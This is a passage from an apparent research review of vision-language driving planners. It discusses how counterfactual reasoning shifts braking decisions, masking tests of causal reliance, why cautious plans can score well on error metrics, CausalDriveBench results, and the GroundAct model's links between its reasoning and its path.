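| Stop | 21.7% → 45.7% | 16.9% → 30.0% |
| Slow down | 38.2% → 36.7% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Keep speed | 59.3% → 45.1% | 69.7% → 53.8% |

The models recognised more situations that called for a stop, but they also braked more often when nothing was wrong. In a separate test on ordinary driving videos, the Qwen model chose to stop or slow down in 69% of cases with the what-if step and 25% without it.

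Half of the test videos called for keeping speed, and a quarter called for each of the other decisions. Overall accuracy therefore fell slightly, from about 45% to 43% for Qwen and from 46% to 42% for VideoLLaMA2. Both models became more likely to brake but no better at judging when to brake. Among the three smaller models, overall accuracy rose by one or two points in two and fell by five points in the third.

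The shift persisted after reinforcement learning. One reward penalised missed stops, which could have caused the caution, so the researchers removed it for Qwen. The gap between the two versions in recognising stops then shrank from 24 to 18 points.

They also tested whether alarming words caused the shift by adding text to videos of ordinary driving. The version with the what-if step braked in 72% of cases after text about hazards and 79% after neutral text, so hazard words alone can't explain the shift.

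### Hiding the cause of an accident

If reasoning about causes made a model rely on them, hiding the cause of an accident should change its decision more often than hiding something irrelevant. In frames from before the collision, Oh and Lee masked either the object that caused the accident, an unrelated object, or a random patch of background. The table shows how often each model's decision changed.

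| Model | What-if step | Cause hidden | Irrelevant object hidden | Background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | no | 45.5% | 46.3% | 47.5% |
| InternVL2-1B | yes | 49.4% | 49.8% | 50.8% |
| InternVL2-2B | no | 40.8% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
| InternVL2-2B | yes | 45.1% | 40.4% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | no | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | yes | 52.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |

People who did the same task changed their decisions mainly when the cause was hidden. Most of the models did not show this pattern. InternVL2-2B reacted slightly more to the cause, but the what-if step hardly increased the difference.

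Hiding only the background changes the model's decision in nearly half of all cases, which weakens the test. The model may be reacting to the mask itself, which looks unlike anything in its training videos, or its answers may vary from run to run. Either effect could make a modest response to the cause hard to detect. Repeating the test on unmasked videos would show how much of the change is random. Removing objects realistically, as in the tests of released planners on edited scenes, would reduce the effect of the mask.

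The models are also small, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Another model wrote the explanations and decisions they were trained on. In a check of 100 videos, people judged 86% of these annotations usable. Oh and Lee caution that their findings may not apply to closed or specialised driving models, including Counterfactual VLA.

### Why cautious plans can score well

To study how counterfactual training can improve benchmark scores, Oh and Lee trained planners with and without the counterfactual part of the OmniDrive data. They counted how often the planned path moved at least half a metre sideways. Across all 5,119 test scenes, the share was 6.6% without counterfactual training and 1.9% with it. In the 1,676 scenes where the human driver had moved that far sideways, the share was 18.9% without it and 5.6% with it.

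On recorded driving, a planner that rarely turns can still have a low average error. Suppose the driver goes straight in 90 of 100 scenes and swerves in 10, and that a planner's error is 0.3 metres when it correctly goes straight and 2 metres when it chooses the wrong manoeuvre. A planner that always goes straight has an average error of

(90 × 0.3 + 10 × 2) / 100 = 0.47 m

A second planner recognises 8 of the 10 swerves, with an error of 0.5 metres in each, but also swerves needlessly in 9 of the 90 other scenes. Its average error is

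(81 × 0.3 + 9 × 2 + 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 2) / 100 = 0.50 m

The first planner scores better even though it misses every swerve. Cautious plans can also lower the collision rate if they are short, as DiffusionDrive's were.

This may explain part of OmniDrive's gains, but Oh and Lee have not shown that it explains all of them. A planner that drove straight through bends should hit more curbs, yet Wang and colleagues found that the curb collision rate fell. Shorter paths could also lower that rate, so settling the question would require comparing path lengths.

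Counterfactual VLA's reasoning can also make its plans more assertive. In one example, it changes a plan to stay behind a slow van into an early lane change with acceleration. In another, it replaces a hesitant right turn with a more decisive one.

### Questions about causes

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) tests whether models can identify causes when asked directly. It labels the objects in 850 nuScenes scenes as active, dormant or distractors. At a junction, a green light that lets the car proceed is active. A pedestrian waiting by the crosswalk is dormant, because they would matter if they stepped forward. A parked car with no effect on the driver is a distractor. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such objects, most with yes-or-no answers.

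The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing, and four scored below chance. The best model and two others were general vision-language models not specially trained as planners. The four driving models that could be compared with general models built on the same language model scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower.

Some of these losses may come from the format of the answers. The benchmark counts an answer as wrong if a program can't find a "yes", a "no" or a letter in it. OmniDrive scored 24.1%, far below what guessing would achieve, possibly because it often failed to answer in the expected form. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily show that a planner has become worse at interpreting traffic.

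Across the 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and path error was only −0.1. Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are decoupled. But with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.62 to 0.48, so there could still be a fairly strong link between correct answers and accurate paths.

The benchmark also includes 1,000 planning tasks in which the model must plan for a change described in words, such as the light turning red. The planned paths were often far from the reference paths, but the images still showed the original scene. A planner that relies more on camera images than on text would fail this test but might still brake correctly for a real red light.

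In another experiment on a single scene, the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with contradictory explanations, and Alpamayo 1.5's path did not change. Manalu and colleagues found clear average effects for the same model over 349 recorded events, so that scene was probably not typical.

### Building the link into the model

In *Grounding What Shapes the Plan*, Cho, Zhou and colleagues (2026) accept that correct reasoning doesn't guarantee a safe plan, and they redesign the model to connect the two. Their model, GroundAct, keeps internal records of up to 64 objects in the scene. When its reasoning mentions one of these objects, the model inserts a marker that points to the object's record, which contains more precise information than the words do.

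GroundAct generates the path in several steps. At each step, it estimates how much room the current path leaves around the objects marked in the reasoning, and corrects the path if it predicts an overlap. Unmarked objects don't affect this correction, so which objects are marked in the text can directly affect where the car goes.

GroundAct, which has 3.9 billion parameters, was competitive with a 34-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA and beat it on several measures. This is evidence that written reasoning can help a planner, although the two models are so different that comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the markers.

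The design would also make an audit easier, because an auditor could delete the marker for a pedestrian, leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged and measure how far the path moved. But the path generator receives the whole scene as well as the marked objects, so it could respond to a cue that is missing from the reasoning. The auditor would still have to change the scene to find such a cue.
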